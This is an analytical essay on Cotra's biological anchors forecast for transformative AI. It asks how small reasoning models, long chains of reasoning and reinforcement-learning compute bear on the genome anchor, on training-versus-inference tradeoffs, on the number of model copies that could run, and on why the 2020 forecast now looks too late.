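Bytes and parameters also play different roles. Cotra's formula includes $P$ because training has to set each parameter, so more parameters require more examples. Compressing a finished model from 16 bits to 4 shrinks its file but doesn't change the training it needed. Much of the genome has no known function, so evolution may not have had to get every byte of DNA right. Genome size also doesn't track intelligence, as the comparison with mice shows.

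### Is a genome more like weights or a learning algorithm?

A commenter on Cotra's draft objected to the analogy, arguing that the genome does not limit how complex the brain can become, because an adult brain also contains what the person has learned. On this view, a model's trained weights correspond to the synapses, and the genome corresponds to the learning algorithm and its settings, such as the architecture and the size of each training step.

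| Biology | Counterpart in the genome anchor | Counterpart in the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | Trained parameters | Learning algorithm and settings |
| One lifetime | One training example | One full training run |
| Many generations | One full training run | Several runs with different settings |

The commenter guessed that researchers would need 10 to 100 full runs to find good settings, but admitted that the number had no particular basis. If each run took the $10^{28}$ FLOP of the lifetime anchor, the total would be $10^{29}$ to $10^{30}$, at least 3,000 times less than the genome anchor's median. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* quotes a review in which David Roodman also favoured a framework with two levels of training. In this framework, individual learning sets the parameters, while evolution, or trial and error by AI researchers, sets the hyperparameters, which govern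 how training works.

If this is right, the genome's counterpart is the code and settings used to train a small reasoning model, such as those Weibo used for VibeThinker-3B, rather than the model's weights.

Cotra came closest to answering this when she told Filan that the 750 million parameters specify "a development algorithm for a baby-like model". That matches the commenter's view that a genome is more like a learning algorithm than an adult's knowledge. But the commenter expected researchers to write most of the algorithm and adjust a few settings, whereas the genome anchor assumes that a training run has to find hundreds of millions of parameter values. Cotra said this could happen in two stages, with the parameters producing a learner that then learns, or in a single model with very few parameters relative to its computation. She called both versions "kind of weird" and gave the anchor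 less weight because researchers did not build models like that.

In the single-model version, the model must store what it learns during its "lifetime" somewhere. One candidate is its internal state, the numbers it carries from one step to the next. The commenter doubted this too, because the recurrent networks then in use usually had more weights than internal state, while a brain has at least 100,000 times as many synapses as the genome has bytes. Today's reasoning models are slightly closer to the brain. After 32,000 tokens, the key-value cache of Qwen3-0.6B takes about three times as much memory as its parameters. That ratio is still far smaller than the brain's, and the cache holds data from a single text rather than years of learning.

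## How should the computation spent on long reasoning be counted in a biological anchor?

A reasoning model can do ten times as much computation on a problem without gaining a single parameter. That is awkward for a biological anchor, which ties the two together with a ratio. For ordinary networks, Cotra builds the ratio from two numbers:

$$\frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{parameter}\cdot\text{second}} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{parameter}\cdot\text{pass}} \times \frac{\text{passes}}{\text{second}}.$$

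The network's design fixes the first number, which is about 2 for a dense language model, ignoring attention. The second depends on how fast someone runs the model. Cotra assumes 0.1 to 10 passes a second for a model working at human speed. She adds in a footnote that researchers can often choose this rate, and that training on very long tasks would probably need thousands of passes a second to finish in a reasonable time.

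### On the contestant's clock

An AIME contestant has an average of 12 minutes per problem. If a 3B model writes 40,000 tokens on one problem, it uses $2.4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP. That averages $3.3 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per second over the contestant's 720 seconds, or about 110 per parameter per second. The last figure doesn't depend on the model's size, because it is twice the number of tokens divided by 720.

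Forty thousand tokens is a round number, and Xu and colleagues do not report VibeThinker-3B's average response length. For comparison, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners*, found that responses to AIME 2025 problems averaged 16,500 tokens for DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model and 20,800 for Qwen3-14B. They cut answers off at 32,000 tokens, so the averages without a cutoff may be somewhat higher. The table adds the AIME 2026 figures for TwIL-8B and Limite 1B.

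| Model | Tokens per problem | FLOP per parameter per second, one attempt | Same, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B | 16,500 | 46 | 1,500 |
| TwIL-8B | 19,500 | 54 | 1,700 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20,800 | 58 | 1,800 |
| Limite 1B | 30,000 | 83 | 2,700 |
| 3B example | 40,000 | 110 | 3,600 |
| Genome anchor | – | 13 million | – |

A single attempt falls well inside Cotra's range of 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per second per parameter. Her central estimate for an ordinary network, $10^{16}$ FLOP per second with $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters, is about 33, and the 3B example is only about three times that. The model makes 56 passes a second, far more than she assumed, but each pass does only 2 FLOP per parameter, near the bottom of her range of 1 to 100.

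With 32 attempts, the ratio exceeds the top of her range but is still about 3,700 times smaller than the genome anchor's 13 million. VibeThinker-3B's voting procedure takes somewhat more computation than this, because the model also checks its own claims. Counting attention roughly doubles the ratio for the 3B example, to 220 for one attempt and 7,000 for 32, and the latter is still about 1,900 times smaller than the genome anchor's.

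In a mixture of experts, the ratio of computation to parameters also depends on which parameters one counts. DeepSeek R1's May 2025 version generated about 23,000 tokens per AIME problem. That comes to 64 FLOP per second for each of its 37 billion active parameters, but only 3.5 for each of the 671 billion it stores. The stored count is the better match for a biological anchor, since training has to set all of those parameters. Cotra cites Google's GShard, an early mixture of experts, as a design that lowers this ratio.

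### Hidden tokens as lived time

The calculation above treats the model's 40,000 tokens as happening within 12 minutes of human time. One could instead convert them into subjective time for the model, as Cotra does for training text. She converts GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens into about 3,000 subjective years of reading, or roughly three tokens a second. At that rate, 40,000 tokens take 3.7 subjective hours.

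At a fixed number of tokens per subjective second, longer reasoning increases the subjective time spent on a problem but not the computation per subjective second. A 3B model at three tokens a second uses $1.8 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP per second, or 6 per parameter, whether it writes a paragraph or a book. This is only approximate, because later tokens require more computation for attention.

A subjective second is the time in which a model processes as much data as a person does in one second, and this definition allows both readings. If "data" means only what arrives from outside, the contestant and the model have each received one short problem, and it is natural to measure time by the contestant's clock. If it also includes the model's own notes, the model has processed 18 times as much as a person would read in those 12 minutes. Nobody knows how many tokens a person's silent thinking would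 fill, so the conversion rate of three tokens a second is a convention.

| Quantity, 3B model and 40,000 tokens | Contestant's clock | Lived time |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the problem | 720 seconds | 13,300 seconds |
| FLOP per second | $3.3 \times 10^{11}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{10}$ |
| FLOP per parameter per second | 110 | 6 |
| FLOP for the problem | $2.4 \times 10^{14}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{14}$ |

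The last row is the same because each column uses a single clock for both the rate and the time it multiplies. Cotra's training formula contains this product, $F \times H$, so either convention gives the right amount of training computation if it is used for both terms. Taking $F$ from the contestant's clock and $H$ from lived time would overstate the computation per example 18-fold, and the reverse would understate it by the same factor.

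I'd use the contestant's clock for comparisons with the brain. Carlsmith's estimate includes all the synapses that fire in an ordinary second, even those that have nothing to do with words, so it should be compared with everything the model computes in an ordinary second of the job. The contestant's clock also suits questions about hardware, such as how many chips it takes to keep up with one worker. Lived time is more useful for questions about feedback, because it measures how much the model has to do before it receives a signal of success or failure.

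Parallel attempts are hard to convert into lived time. One could count 32 attempts as one person working for 118 hours or as 32 people working for 3.7 hours each. The second description is closer to what happens, because the attempts are independent until the vote.

### What would brain-like computation look like in a small model?

To match the genome anchor's $10^{16}$ FLOP per second, an ordinary language model with 750 million parameters would have to write about 6.7 million tokens every second. Over a 12-minute contest problem, it would write 4.8 billion tokens, or 120,000 attempts of 40,000 tokens each. In a day it would write 580 billion tokens, nearly twice GPT-3's training text.

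The model could not write these tokens as one chain, because it would have to finish each token in 0.15 microseconds before starting the next. At a more ordinary 100 tokens a second per chain, it would need 67,000 chains running in parallel. The computation would therefore resemble many separate attempts at the same problem more than one long line of reasoning.

A single chain of reasoning could also use up the budget through attention, because the total computation for attention grows with the square of the chain's length. In a 750-million-parameter network with 28 layers and 16 heads of width 128, where every token attends to all earlier ones, a chain reaches the full 12-minute budget of $7.2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP after about 8 million tokens. Nearly all of that computation would go into attending to earlier tokens. This meets the anchor's ratio in theory, but the model would have to generate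 about 11,000 tokens a second, one after another, and the small models in current experiments stop improving at far shorter lengths.

Long reasoning therefore brings a small model closer to the genome anchor by multiplying its computation by tens, or by thousands with many attempts. The anchor requires millions of times the computation of one pass per second, and the extra computation must also be useful.

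### One reward for 40,000 tokens

The length of an attempt affects the horizon $H$ during training. In pretraining, the model predicts one token and immediately gets a correction, so the horizon is about a third of a subjective second. In basic RLVR, the model gets one reward after writing a whole solution, so the horizon for a 40,000-token attempt is 3.7 subjective hours.

| Tokens before the reward | Subjective time at three tokens a second |
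|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 seconds |
| 40,000 | 3.7 hours |
| 1 million | 3.9 days |
| 95 million | 1 year |
| 520 million | 5.5 years |

Current contest training falls in Cotra's "medium" category, which runs from 17 subjective minutes to 1.7 weeks. The genome anchor's typical example lasts 5.5 subjective years, which would take 520 million tokens. At 100 tokens a second, one such attempt would take two months, and the model would learn nothing from it until the end. This is why Cotra expects long-horizon training to need a much faster model.

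Longer attempts also increase the computation needed for each reward. Counting attention, a 64,000-token attempt by the 3B example model takes about twice as much computation as a 40,000-token one.

However, 3.7 hours would be the wrong horizon to use for all of training in Cotra's formula. With her values of $K = 1{,}700$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, the formula implies that a 32B model would need about 430 billion examples. DeepSeek used about five million attempts to train a 32B model by reinforcement learning alone. That was enough because pretraining had already set the parameters to useful values, and reinforcement learning only had to adjust them.

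Cotra suggests averaging the horizon over all the examples in such cases. Suppose a model trains on 36 trillion tokens of ordinary text, then on five million reinforcement-learning attempts of 40,000 tokens each. The attempts contain 200 billion tokens, so they raise the average horizon from 1 token to 1.006, or by about half a per cent. If one example in a hundred were instead a 40,000-token attempt, the average would be 401 tokens, or a little over two minutes, and training would take 400 times as much computation as training on single tokens alone.

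She is unsure which of these pictures would hold for a transformative model. In one, the model learns nearly everything from generative training on short examples and needs only a little fine-tuning. In another, skills such as learning efficiently require 1% or 10% of the examples to be long. In a third, the share of examples shrinks steadily as the horizon grows, and the average horizon depends almost entirely on how fast it shrinks. Under her assumptions, one plausible setting gives an average of 15 subjective minutes and another gives 4.4 years. Today's small reasoning models fit the first picture, but contest problems do not test whether a model can learn a new job over several months.

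### Ways to shorten the horizon

Distillation replaces the single reward with a correction at every token. A student trained to copy a teacher's 20,000-token solution therefore has a training horizon of one token, even though the reasoning is long. Cotra anticipated something like this in 2020, when she suggested that researchers might turn a long-horizon problem into a short-horizon one. They would train a model on short reasoning steps, chain many of them together to reach a decision, then train the model to imitate the result of this slow process.

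The teacher model also had to be trained, so part of the long-horizon computation was spent on its training instead of the student's. The first system with a given ability may have no stronger teacher to copy.

Training can also use shorter attempts than the model will make later. Xu, Bai and colleagues trained reasoning models with the thinking section left empty, which cuts the length of an answer by more than 70%. They trained Qwen3-4B this way with a limit of 4,000 tokens, raised it in two steps to 16,000, and switched thinking back on for the test. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 73.6% to 79.9%, while ordinary reinforcement learning with a 32,000-token limit and the same total computation reached 75.7%.

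Imposing a short token limit alone does not work. With thinking left on, reinforcement learning at 4,000 tokens cut the same model's accuracy by more than 40%. The successful version also began with a model that had already learned long reasoning from a teacher. Still, its success fits another of Cotra's suggestions, that some skills learned on short tasks carry over to longer ones. It also means that one can't infer the training horizon from the length of a finished model's answers.

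### Does one bit per attempt make reinforcement learning too inefficient?

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord describes the problem of sparse rewards in terms of information. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, while he estimates that each token carries about three bits during most of pretraining. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, reinforcement learning supplies at most 0.0001 bits per token, and for agents that write a million tokens per task, at most a millionth of a bit. He concludes that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information than pretraining for the same computation.

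The model gets the full bit only if it succeeds half the time. With a success rate of $p$, the average information is

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The pass-or-fail result of an attempt carries 1 bit of information when the model has a 50% chance of success, and about a quarter of a bit when the chance is 4.3%, the score of VibeThinker-1.5B's base model on AIME 2025. Fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions first, as Weibo did, therefore makes each later attempt more informative as well as more likely to succeed.

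A forecaster who has already lengthened $H$ should not also multiply by Ord's factor. Pretraining on 40,000 tokens supplies about 120,000 bits, while one attempt of that length supplies at most one. A factor of 40,000 in that gap comes from the length of the attempt, which $H$ already includes. The remaining factor is three per example, or more when the model nearly always fails.

Ord points out that his figures are ceilings, and that a bit about whether a solution worked may be far more useful than a bit about the wording of a hasty internet comment. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) develops this point in reply to him. Reinforcement learning often brings large gains within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within ten. Fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts tends to work less well than reinforcement learning, even though it gives feedback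 on every token. The essay argues that this is because most of what pretraining teaches has little to do with the task, so the useful part of the signal gets lost in the rest, while the reward concerns only the task.

The essay accepts Ord's arithmetic and much of its consequence. A few well-chosen bits of information can change a pretrained model slightly, but they can't teach it a language from scratch. This agrees with the experiment in which training 26 bytes of parameters sharply raised a 7B model's score on grade-school math problems. It suggests that a biological anchor should count reinforcement learning as a small addition to a large short-horizon compute estimate, as long as the desired skill is close to something the model can already do.

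In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also argues that the returns diminish quickly, and estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The estimate comes largely from a chart that OpenAI published with its o1 model. In that chart, 100 times more inference raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more training raised it from about 33% to 66%.

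Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that extra inference often looks like a better use of computation than extra training, but questions the size of the gap. The chart has few points and no numbers on its horizontal axis, and a later training method improved more than twice as fast with computation as GRPO did on comparable tests. The low information per token also doesn't show that later gains are harder to get than earlier ones, because a constant penalty raises the computation needed for all of them. The penalty would have to grow during training to make later gains harder, as it would if a developer spent 100 times more computation on ten times as many attempts, each ten times as long.

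### What belongs on the bill

The training computation counted for a small reasoning model can be either the amount it took to create the ability or the amount the next developer would need to reproduce it. A biological anchor estimates the former, because it concerns the first transformative system.

| Computation | To create the ability | For the next developer |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the base model | Count | Leave out if the model is open |
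| Training the teacher | Count | Leave out if the teacher is available |
| Writing the teacher's solutions | Count, with rejects | Count, unless a public dataset has them |
| Fine-tuning the student | Count | Count |
| The student's own attempts | Count, with discards | Count, with discards |
| Answering users | Count as inference | Count as inference |

Limite 1B shows how much the first two rows matter, since its own compute is a small part of the total needed to produce it. Its pretraining took about $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. VibeThinker-3B generated the 5.5 million solutions used for its distillation. At 5,000 tokens each, slightly more than their actual average, this took about $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, or a ninth as much. But VibeThinker-3B was built from an Alibaba model, and every trillion tokens of pretraining for a 3B model takes $1.8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, 12 times Limite's entire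 pretraining. Weibo also used other teacher models for VibeThinker-3B but has not published their names or sizes.

Rejected work is easy to leave out of the count. For VibeThinker-3B, it includes the teachers' discarded solutions and the attempts that Weibo's older 1.5B model made to identify hard problems. Discards are common in reinforcement learning too. When Xu, Bai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, over 78% of its attempts were correct, and only about 30% of the problems produced the mixture of right and wrong answers that the model could learn from.

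The opposite error is to count the same computation more than once. One teacher model can help train hundreds of students, so adding all of its training computation to each student would count it hundreds of times in an industry total. The attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning are technically inference, but they should be counted as training. If Weibo reused any of them for self-distillation, the computation that produced them should be counted only once.

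Reinforcement learning usually accounts for a small share of a small model's training compute. Xu, Bai and colleagues cite about 8,000 H800 GPU hours for Polaris, a project that trained a 4B model with attempts of up to 52,000 tokens. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, that would be $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Pretraining a 4B model on 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba did, takes about 75 times as much. The true figure for Polaris is probably lower, because chips generating long answers spend much of their time waiting for memory. Reinforcement learning's share would therefore be larger if measured in GPU hours than in FLOP.

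### From one requirement to a curve

Cotra's formula uses the same $F$ for training and for running the finished model, but with long reasoning the two can differ. A developer can train a model with short answers and then let it think for longer, or run it many times, so many pairs of training compute $T$ and inference compute $I$ can give the same ability.

Epoch AI describes such a curve near any point on it. If cutting training by $\beta$ orders of magnitude requires $\alpha$ orders of magnitude more inference, then all the pairs

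$$\left(10^{-\beta t}\,T,\ 10^{\alpha t}\,I\right)$$

perform equally well, for moderate values of $t$. The total is smallest when training takes a share $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ of it. Forethought offers a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. That makes $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.7$, so the cheapest plan puts 59% of the computation into training.

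But the cheapest plan may not be the first one that anybody can afford. A developer who wants to run a transformative model only a few times could accept a very high cost per use in return for a smaller training run. The table applies the same rule to the genome anchor's median, only as an illustration, since nobody has tested the rule anywhere near this scale. It assumes that training takes $10^7$ seconds, or about four months, and that the same chips then run the model at human speed.

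| Training FLOP | FLOP per second for each copy | Copies the training hardware can run |
|---|---|---|
| $3 \times 10^{33}$ | $10^{16}$ | 30 billion |
| $3 \times 10^{32}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{17}$ | 110 million |
| $3 \times 10^{31}$ | $7.2 \times 10^{18}$ | 420,000 |

A hundredfold cut in training computation reduces the number of copies about 70,000-fold, because the cluster is smaller and each copy uses more of it. Someone may then be able to train a transformative model years before enough copies can run to transform much. In Cotra's original version, the two dates nearly coincide, because hardware that can train the model can run more copies of it than there are people.

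### How many copies could run?

The same calculation is less speculative for today's models. Training a dense model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes $6ND$ FLOP, and each token it later writes takes $2N$. If training lasts $\Delta t$ seconds, the same hardware can therefore write

$$\frac{6ND/\Delta t}{2N} = \frac{3D}{\Delta t}$$

tokens per second. The parameter count cancels out. What matters is how much text the developer trained the model on.

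Training a 500B model on 10 trillion tokens takes $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and training a 3B model on 36 trillion takes $6.5 \times 10^{23}$. If each training run lasts four months, the cluster used for the 500B model can then run it at 3 million tokens a second. The cluster used for the 3B model is 46 times less powerful but can run its smaller model at 10.8 million tokens a second. The table shows how many AIME contestants each cluster could keep pace with, at one problem every 12 minutes.

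| Tokens per problem | 500B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.3 million | 16 million |
| 40,000 | 54,000 | 190,000 |
| 32 attempts of 40,000 | 1,700 | 6,100 |

These figures are upper limits, because they leave out attention and the time that chips spend reading memory, both of which lower the real figures most when answers are long. They also don't measure whether the two models solve the same problems. But the size of an AI workforce depends strongly on the length of its reasoning, since going from a short answer to 32 long attempts cuts the workforce by a factor of 2,560.

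Ord draws the same conclusion in his essay for Forethought. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had estimated that the hardware used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it. If a developer reaches the same ability through 100 times more inference, only 1% as many copies can run when the model is ready. The first human-level systems might also cost more than the people they could replace.

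Epoch AI replies that this shortage would not last. It roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year, as smaller models catch up, answers get shorter and chips improve. Between April and December 2025, for instance, the cost of scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, fell about threefold. At five- to tenfold a year, it would take two to three years to reverse a hundredfold drop in the number of copies. It could take longer for work outside benchmarks, because Epoch AI warns that distilled models tend to be more brittle than their scores suggest.

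## Do small reasoning models make a low parameter count for transformative AI more likely?

Cotra doubted the genome anchor in 2020 partly because nobody had got impressive results from few parameters and a lot of computation, or built a model that could learn a complex new skill, such as a game, within several subjective minutes.

Small reasoning models supply part of what was missing. VibeThinker-3B and Limite 1B each solve over 90% of AIME 2026 by computing for longer with the same few parameters. But Cotra was thinking of millions of FLOP per parameter at each step, and a small model working on a contest problem performs only about 100 FLOP per parameter for each second of a contestant's time.

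She also specified a small number of training examples per parameter, and her median for the genome anchor implies about two. Limite's pretraining alone used about 230 tokens per parameter, and Qwen3-4B's used 9,000. Their developers kept these models small by training them for much longer, which is the opposite of what she had in mind.

It is harder to judge whether small models have become better at learning new skills. In an October 2025 interview with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that models seem most intelligent when they notice a mistake and back up, because they are then learning from their own text. Small reasoning models often do this. But contest problems use mathematics already covered in training, and the published tests of VibeThinker-3B and Limite 1B don't include tasks like learning an unfamiliar game.

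### Karpathy's cognitive core

Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expects much of intelligence to fit into a small model. He told Patel that researchers should find ways to remove a model's knowledge and keep a "cognitive core", the part that holds its methods for solving problems. He thinks a billion parameters could be enough for this core. He said that "in 20 years" one could have a very productive conversation with a model of that size, which would detect when it lacked a fact and look it up.

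His main reason is the poor quality of training data. He thinks a random document from a frontier laboratory's pretraining set is mostly garbage, so developers need huge models to compress the whole set, and most of that compression is memorizing rather than thinking. Better models could filter the text down to the parts that teach reasoning, and a small model could then learn from a stronger one trained on the filtered text.

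Karpathy also suspects that memorized knowledge hinders models. For example, when he wrote nanochat, a compact program for building a chatbot from start to finish, coding assistants kept trying to add a standard component that he had deliberately replaced with his own.

Later results fit what Karpathy said about data. Limite, whose pretraining text contains many solved problems, far outscores a MobileLLM-R1 model of nearly the same size, though its post-training also differed. His figure of a billion parameters has much less support. Patel asked why the core wouldn't shrink to tens of millions of parameters, given how fast small models were improving. Karpathy replied that it should take at least a billion "knobs" to do something interesting. He did not derive the number from the genome, so its closeness to 750 million does not independently support the anchor.

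The idea makes the comparison with a genome less strange. Patel objected that a genome is more like a learning algorithm than like trained weights, while pretraining fills a model with knowledge. Karpathy largely agreed, but said pretraining also builds general methods for learning and solving problems. A core that kept only those methods would be closer to what a genome contains.

However, at the contest rate of about 110 FLOP per parameter per second, a billion-parameter core would run on about $10^{11}$ FLOP per second, roughly 100,000 times less than the genome anchor assumes. Cotra considered a model that uses this little compute under the lifetime anchor. She thought the most plausible way for that anchor to be right was a model that runs on $10^{11}$ or $10^{12}$ FLOP per subjective second and learns from examples of one to ten seconds. But she considered such a small model quite unlikely,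 because it would mean that human designs were much more efficient than brains.

She also saw evidence against the lifetime anchor in the fact that many companies could already have afforded the training, but none had produced a transformative model. This argument is stronger for a 3B model. Pretraining one on 36 trillion tokens would cost about $1 million at $2 per GPU hour, which hundreds of organisations could pay. If a few billion parameters are enough for transformative AI, developers must still lack something else, such as the right data, feedback or training method.

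### Twelve minutes and five years

The genome anchor's typical training example lasts 5.5 subjective years, about 240,000 times as long as the 12 minutes an AIME contestant has for each problem. Success on such short, checkable problems could be a poor guide to abilities that take years to learn.

Frontier models' skills carry over to longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models can now complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. This shows that models can do tasks much longer than a contest problem without years-long training examples, although task length is not the same as Cotra's training horizon.

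Those models are frontier systems, though. The best available evidence on how small models handle longer work comes from IBM's Granite family, in which the 8B model completes far fewer of SWE-Bench Pro's software tasks than the 30B model.

Contest scores also do little to distinguish the genome anchor from its rivals, because the rivals don't imply that short tasks need an enormous network. Cotra thought it likely that models trained on short tasks could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of the economically valuable work people do. Her examples included two code-completion tools that ran on models of about 0.37 and 1.5 billion parameters.

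Suppose a forecaster assigns a 3% probability to the literal reading of the genome anchor, in which a transformative model has about 750 million parameters. (Cotra gave no separate figure for this reading.) If the 2026 contest scores were twice as likely under that reading as under the alternatives, the probability would rise to about 6%. For it to reach 25%, the scores would have to be about eleven times as likely, which is hard to defend for tests this short.

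### Skills that a larger model found first

Weibo trained VibeThinker-3B on solutions by stronger models, and Paradigma trained Limite 1B on solutions by VibeThinker-3B. Larger networks therefore did much of the search for good ways to reason, and the small ones learned from the results. Karpathy thinks almost every small model comes from distillation, and that a cognitive core probably would too.

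A student model's size shows how many parameters are enough to hold a skill, even if another model learned it first, which is why the contest scores count as evidence. But Cotra also doubted that gradient descent could find a transformative program among models with 750 million parameters, even if one existed. Training a student to copy its teacher skips most of that search, so the student's success does not address her doubt.

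Small models have matched larger systems' contest scores six to nineteen months later. If transformative AI followed the same path, the first such system would be large, and a forecast of its date would depend on that system's size. The size of smaller models trained on its outputs would affect what happened next, including how many copies could run and who could afford one.

A small model could do without a teacher model if it learned from its own output. Reinforcement learning does this when a program can check the answers. When no program can, Karpathy sees a problem with training a model on its own reflections, because they are very similar. He said that ChatGPT tells only about three different jokes. Any one sample looks fine, but a model that trains on too many of them gets worse.

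### Can a small model look up the rest?

A 3B model recalls far fewer obscure facts than one with hundreds of billions of parameters. Xu and colleagues accept this limit and say their results are not meant to show that a model this small could replace a large general-purpose model.

The usual reply is that a model can look facts up, as people do. This takes relatively little computation. A 3B model needs about 75 trillion FLOP to read a 10,000-token document, a sixth of what it uses to write a 40,000-token solution.

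Knowing what to look for is harder, since a model that wasn't trained on a theorem is unlikely to search for it. Karpathy also said that a model that has to look up everything can't think in its head, so the core would still need a basic education. Missing knowledge may partly explain why Limite scores less than half as much as the far larger GLM 5.2 on questions from recent mathematics papers. A direct test would be to give Limite or VibeThinker-3B a search tool and repeat the questions, but nobody seems to have published one.

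Looking up a fact is also much easier than learning a job. A model stores what it reads while working in its key-value cache. Patel calculates that the 70B version of Llama 3 adds 320 kilobytes to its cache per token, while its weights amount to only 0.07 bits per pretraining token. The cache of Qwen3-0.6B grows by about 110 kilobytes per token. At three tokens a second, a subjective year of reading would fill about 10 terabytes, while the model's parameters take up 1.2 gigabytes.

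Karpathy thinks people distil the day's experience into their brains during sleep, and that language models have no equivalent. A developer could add one by continuing to train the weights, but a small model would then have to fit the new knowledge into its few parameters. The genome anchor concerns the ability to learn over years, so the lack of such a process counts against it more than a lack of factual knowledge does.

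### Three billion parameters in Cotra's formula

Cotra's formula multiplies computation per subjective second ($F$), the horizon ($H$) and the number of examples ($KP^{\alpha}$). To see what small reasoning models would change, we set $P$ to 3 billion and $F$ to $3.3 \times 10^{11}$, the rate at which a 3B model computes if it writes 40,000 tokens in a contestant's 12 minutes. We keep $H$ at 5.5 years and $\alpha$ at 0.8, and choose $K$ so that the original inputs give Cotra's median.

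| Inputs | $F$ (FLOP per second) | $P$ | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome anchor | $10^{16}$ | $7.5 \times 10^{8}$ | $3 \times 10^{33}$ |
| New $P$ only | $10^{16}$ | $3 \times 10^{9}$ | $9 \times 10^{33}$ |
| New $F$ only | $3.3 \times 10^{11}$ | $7.5 \times 10^{8}$ | $1 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Both | $3.3 \times 10^{11}$ | $3 \times 10^{9}$ | $3 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Both, with 32 attempts | $1.1 \times 10^{13}$ | $3 \times 10^{9}$ | $1 \times 10^{31}$ |

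With both changes, the estimate falls 10,000-fold. The 30,000-fold drop in $F$ accounts for the whole fall, since the new parameter count alone would triple the estimate. So a forecaster who learns only that a few billion parameters are enough, and still expects brain-like computation, should raise the genome anchor's estimate slightly.

The figure of $3 \times 10^{29}$ is not a forecast, because it assumes without evidence that the new $F$ is enough for transformative work. Cotra based her $F$ on the brain, as an estimate of what such work might require. The new $F$ is the amount of computation that one kind of model uses for school mathematics, and the contest results don't show that the same rate would be enough to run a company or a research programme.

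The horizon causes another problem. At 56 tokens per second, one example of 5.5 years would contain nearly ten billion tokens, and the formula requires about five billion such examples. The figure of $3.3 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per second also leaves out attention, which is tolerable over 40,000 tokens but not over ten billion. If every token attended to every earlier one, the same 3B model would average about $8 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP per second, more than the genome anchor's figure, and the saving would disappear. A developer could avoid this with sparse attention or summaries, but the model would then need another way to retain what it had learned years before.

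With a horizon of 12 minutes instead, the formula gives about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, roughly twice the compute needed to pretrain a 3B model on 36 trillion tokens. That is reasonable for a contest model, although the agreement is partly luck, since most of such a model's training gives feedback at every token. The $3 \times 10^{29}$ estimate is 240,000 times larger because it assumes that feedback takes years, and contest scores provide no evidence about that assumption.

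### Why the 2020 forecast now looks too late

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model put the arrival of transformative AI in the 2050s. By February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander thought this was about twenty years too late, and he examines the error in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He relies on John Crox's 2025 review of Tom Davidson's updated version of the model. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with algorithmic efficiency, to grow 3.6-fold a year. Using data from Epoch AI, Crox found that it grew 10.7-fold a year.

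Algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. Algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, compared with the forecast of 1.3 times. The rest came from computation, partly because developers trained for longer. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, its date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system called AlexNet halved every 16 months. She then assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers can't directly optimise for a transformative task before any model can do it. Alexander argues that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with little left to improve, and that algorithms advance faster on hard ones. Cotra had warned that she spent less time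 on this part of her forecasting model than on any other.

For the genome anchor, she assumed that the compute requirement would halve every three years and could fall at most 1,000-fold by 2100. If it had instead fallen threefold each year, it would have dropped about 730-fold in the first six years, from $3 \times 10^{33}$ to $4 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP. But progress on today's language models may not transfer to training with such long examples. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that many innovations help little, or even do harm, in small training runs and become more valuable as compute grows. Small models trained without a teacher might therefore have gained less than frontier models.

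These growth rates also mean that the parameter count has little effect on the forecast date. At 10.7-fold a year, the 10,000-fold fall in the sensitivity check shifts the date by about four years, and the threefold rise from the new $P$ shifts it by about six months. Alexander similarly finds that the forecast barely changes if he drops every anchor except a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days.

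He considers test-time compute a minor cause of the error. It visibly bent the trend around 2024, but he thinks the effect was probably too small to matter in a model that spans twelve orders of magnitude.

Reasoning models may have sped up AI progress overall. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its general index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist separated the trend by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* and found that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. The blogger suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both accelerations.

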